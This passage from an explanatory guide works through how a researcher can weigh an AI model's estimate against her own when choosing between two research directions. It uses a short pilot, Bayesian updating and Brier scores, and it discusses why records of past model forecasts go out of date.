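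Any such record becomes outdated as new models are released. By the time a pool had 194 finished projects, its members would be using different systems, and the old results could understate a better model's reliability or fail to reflect a new bias. Laboratories could reduce the problem by saving what they knew at the time of each decision, along with the eventual outcome, and testing every new model on the same decisions. The cases would have to stay unpublished, because a model that had access to the outcomes would only be repeating them. Until someone builds such a collection, a researcher can start with an older model's record and give more weight to recent results.

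### Applying the practices to A and B

The researcher already knows that her AI prefers A, so she cannot rank the directions without that influence, but she can still write down her estimates before reading more of its argument. She gives A a 20% chance of working and keeps the payoffs from the pilot example. In a new conversation, without saying which direction she prefers, she describes her equipment and unpublished results and asks for five directions. She then asks for the evidence for and against A and B, the assumptions behind each, and the passages that support them. The AI gives A a 50% chance.

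She spends two days checking the claims that A depends on. She has a model from another company check each one, and asks a colleague in the neighbouring field whether the main technique is practical for a newcomer. If a crucial claim is false, she goes back to B, having lost only two days. Otherwise she plans a one-week pilot of the step most likely to fail and writes down what would count as success.

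If the pilot is right 80% of the time, a success raises her estimate for A from 20% to 50%, and the AI's from 50% to 80%. A failure lowers hers to 6% and the AI's to 20%. A is the better choice whenever its chance of working exceeds 35%, so by either estimate, A is better after a success and B is better after a failure. She and the AI still disagree about how likely A is to work, but she can now choose without settling that.

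Their estimates for A before the pilot also imply different forecasts of the pilot's result. Hers imply a 32% chance of success, and the AI's imply 50%. The AI will have the better Brier score if the pilot succeeds (0.25 to her 0.46), and she will if it fails (0.10 to the AI's 0.25). Either way, she can add only one entry to the record, which is far too few to show which of them is the better judge.
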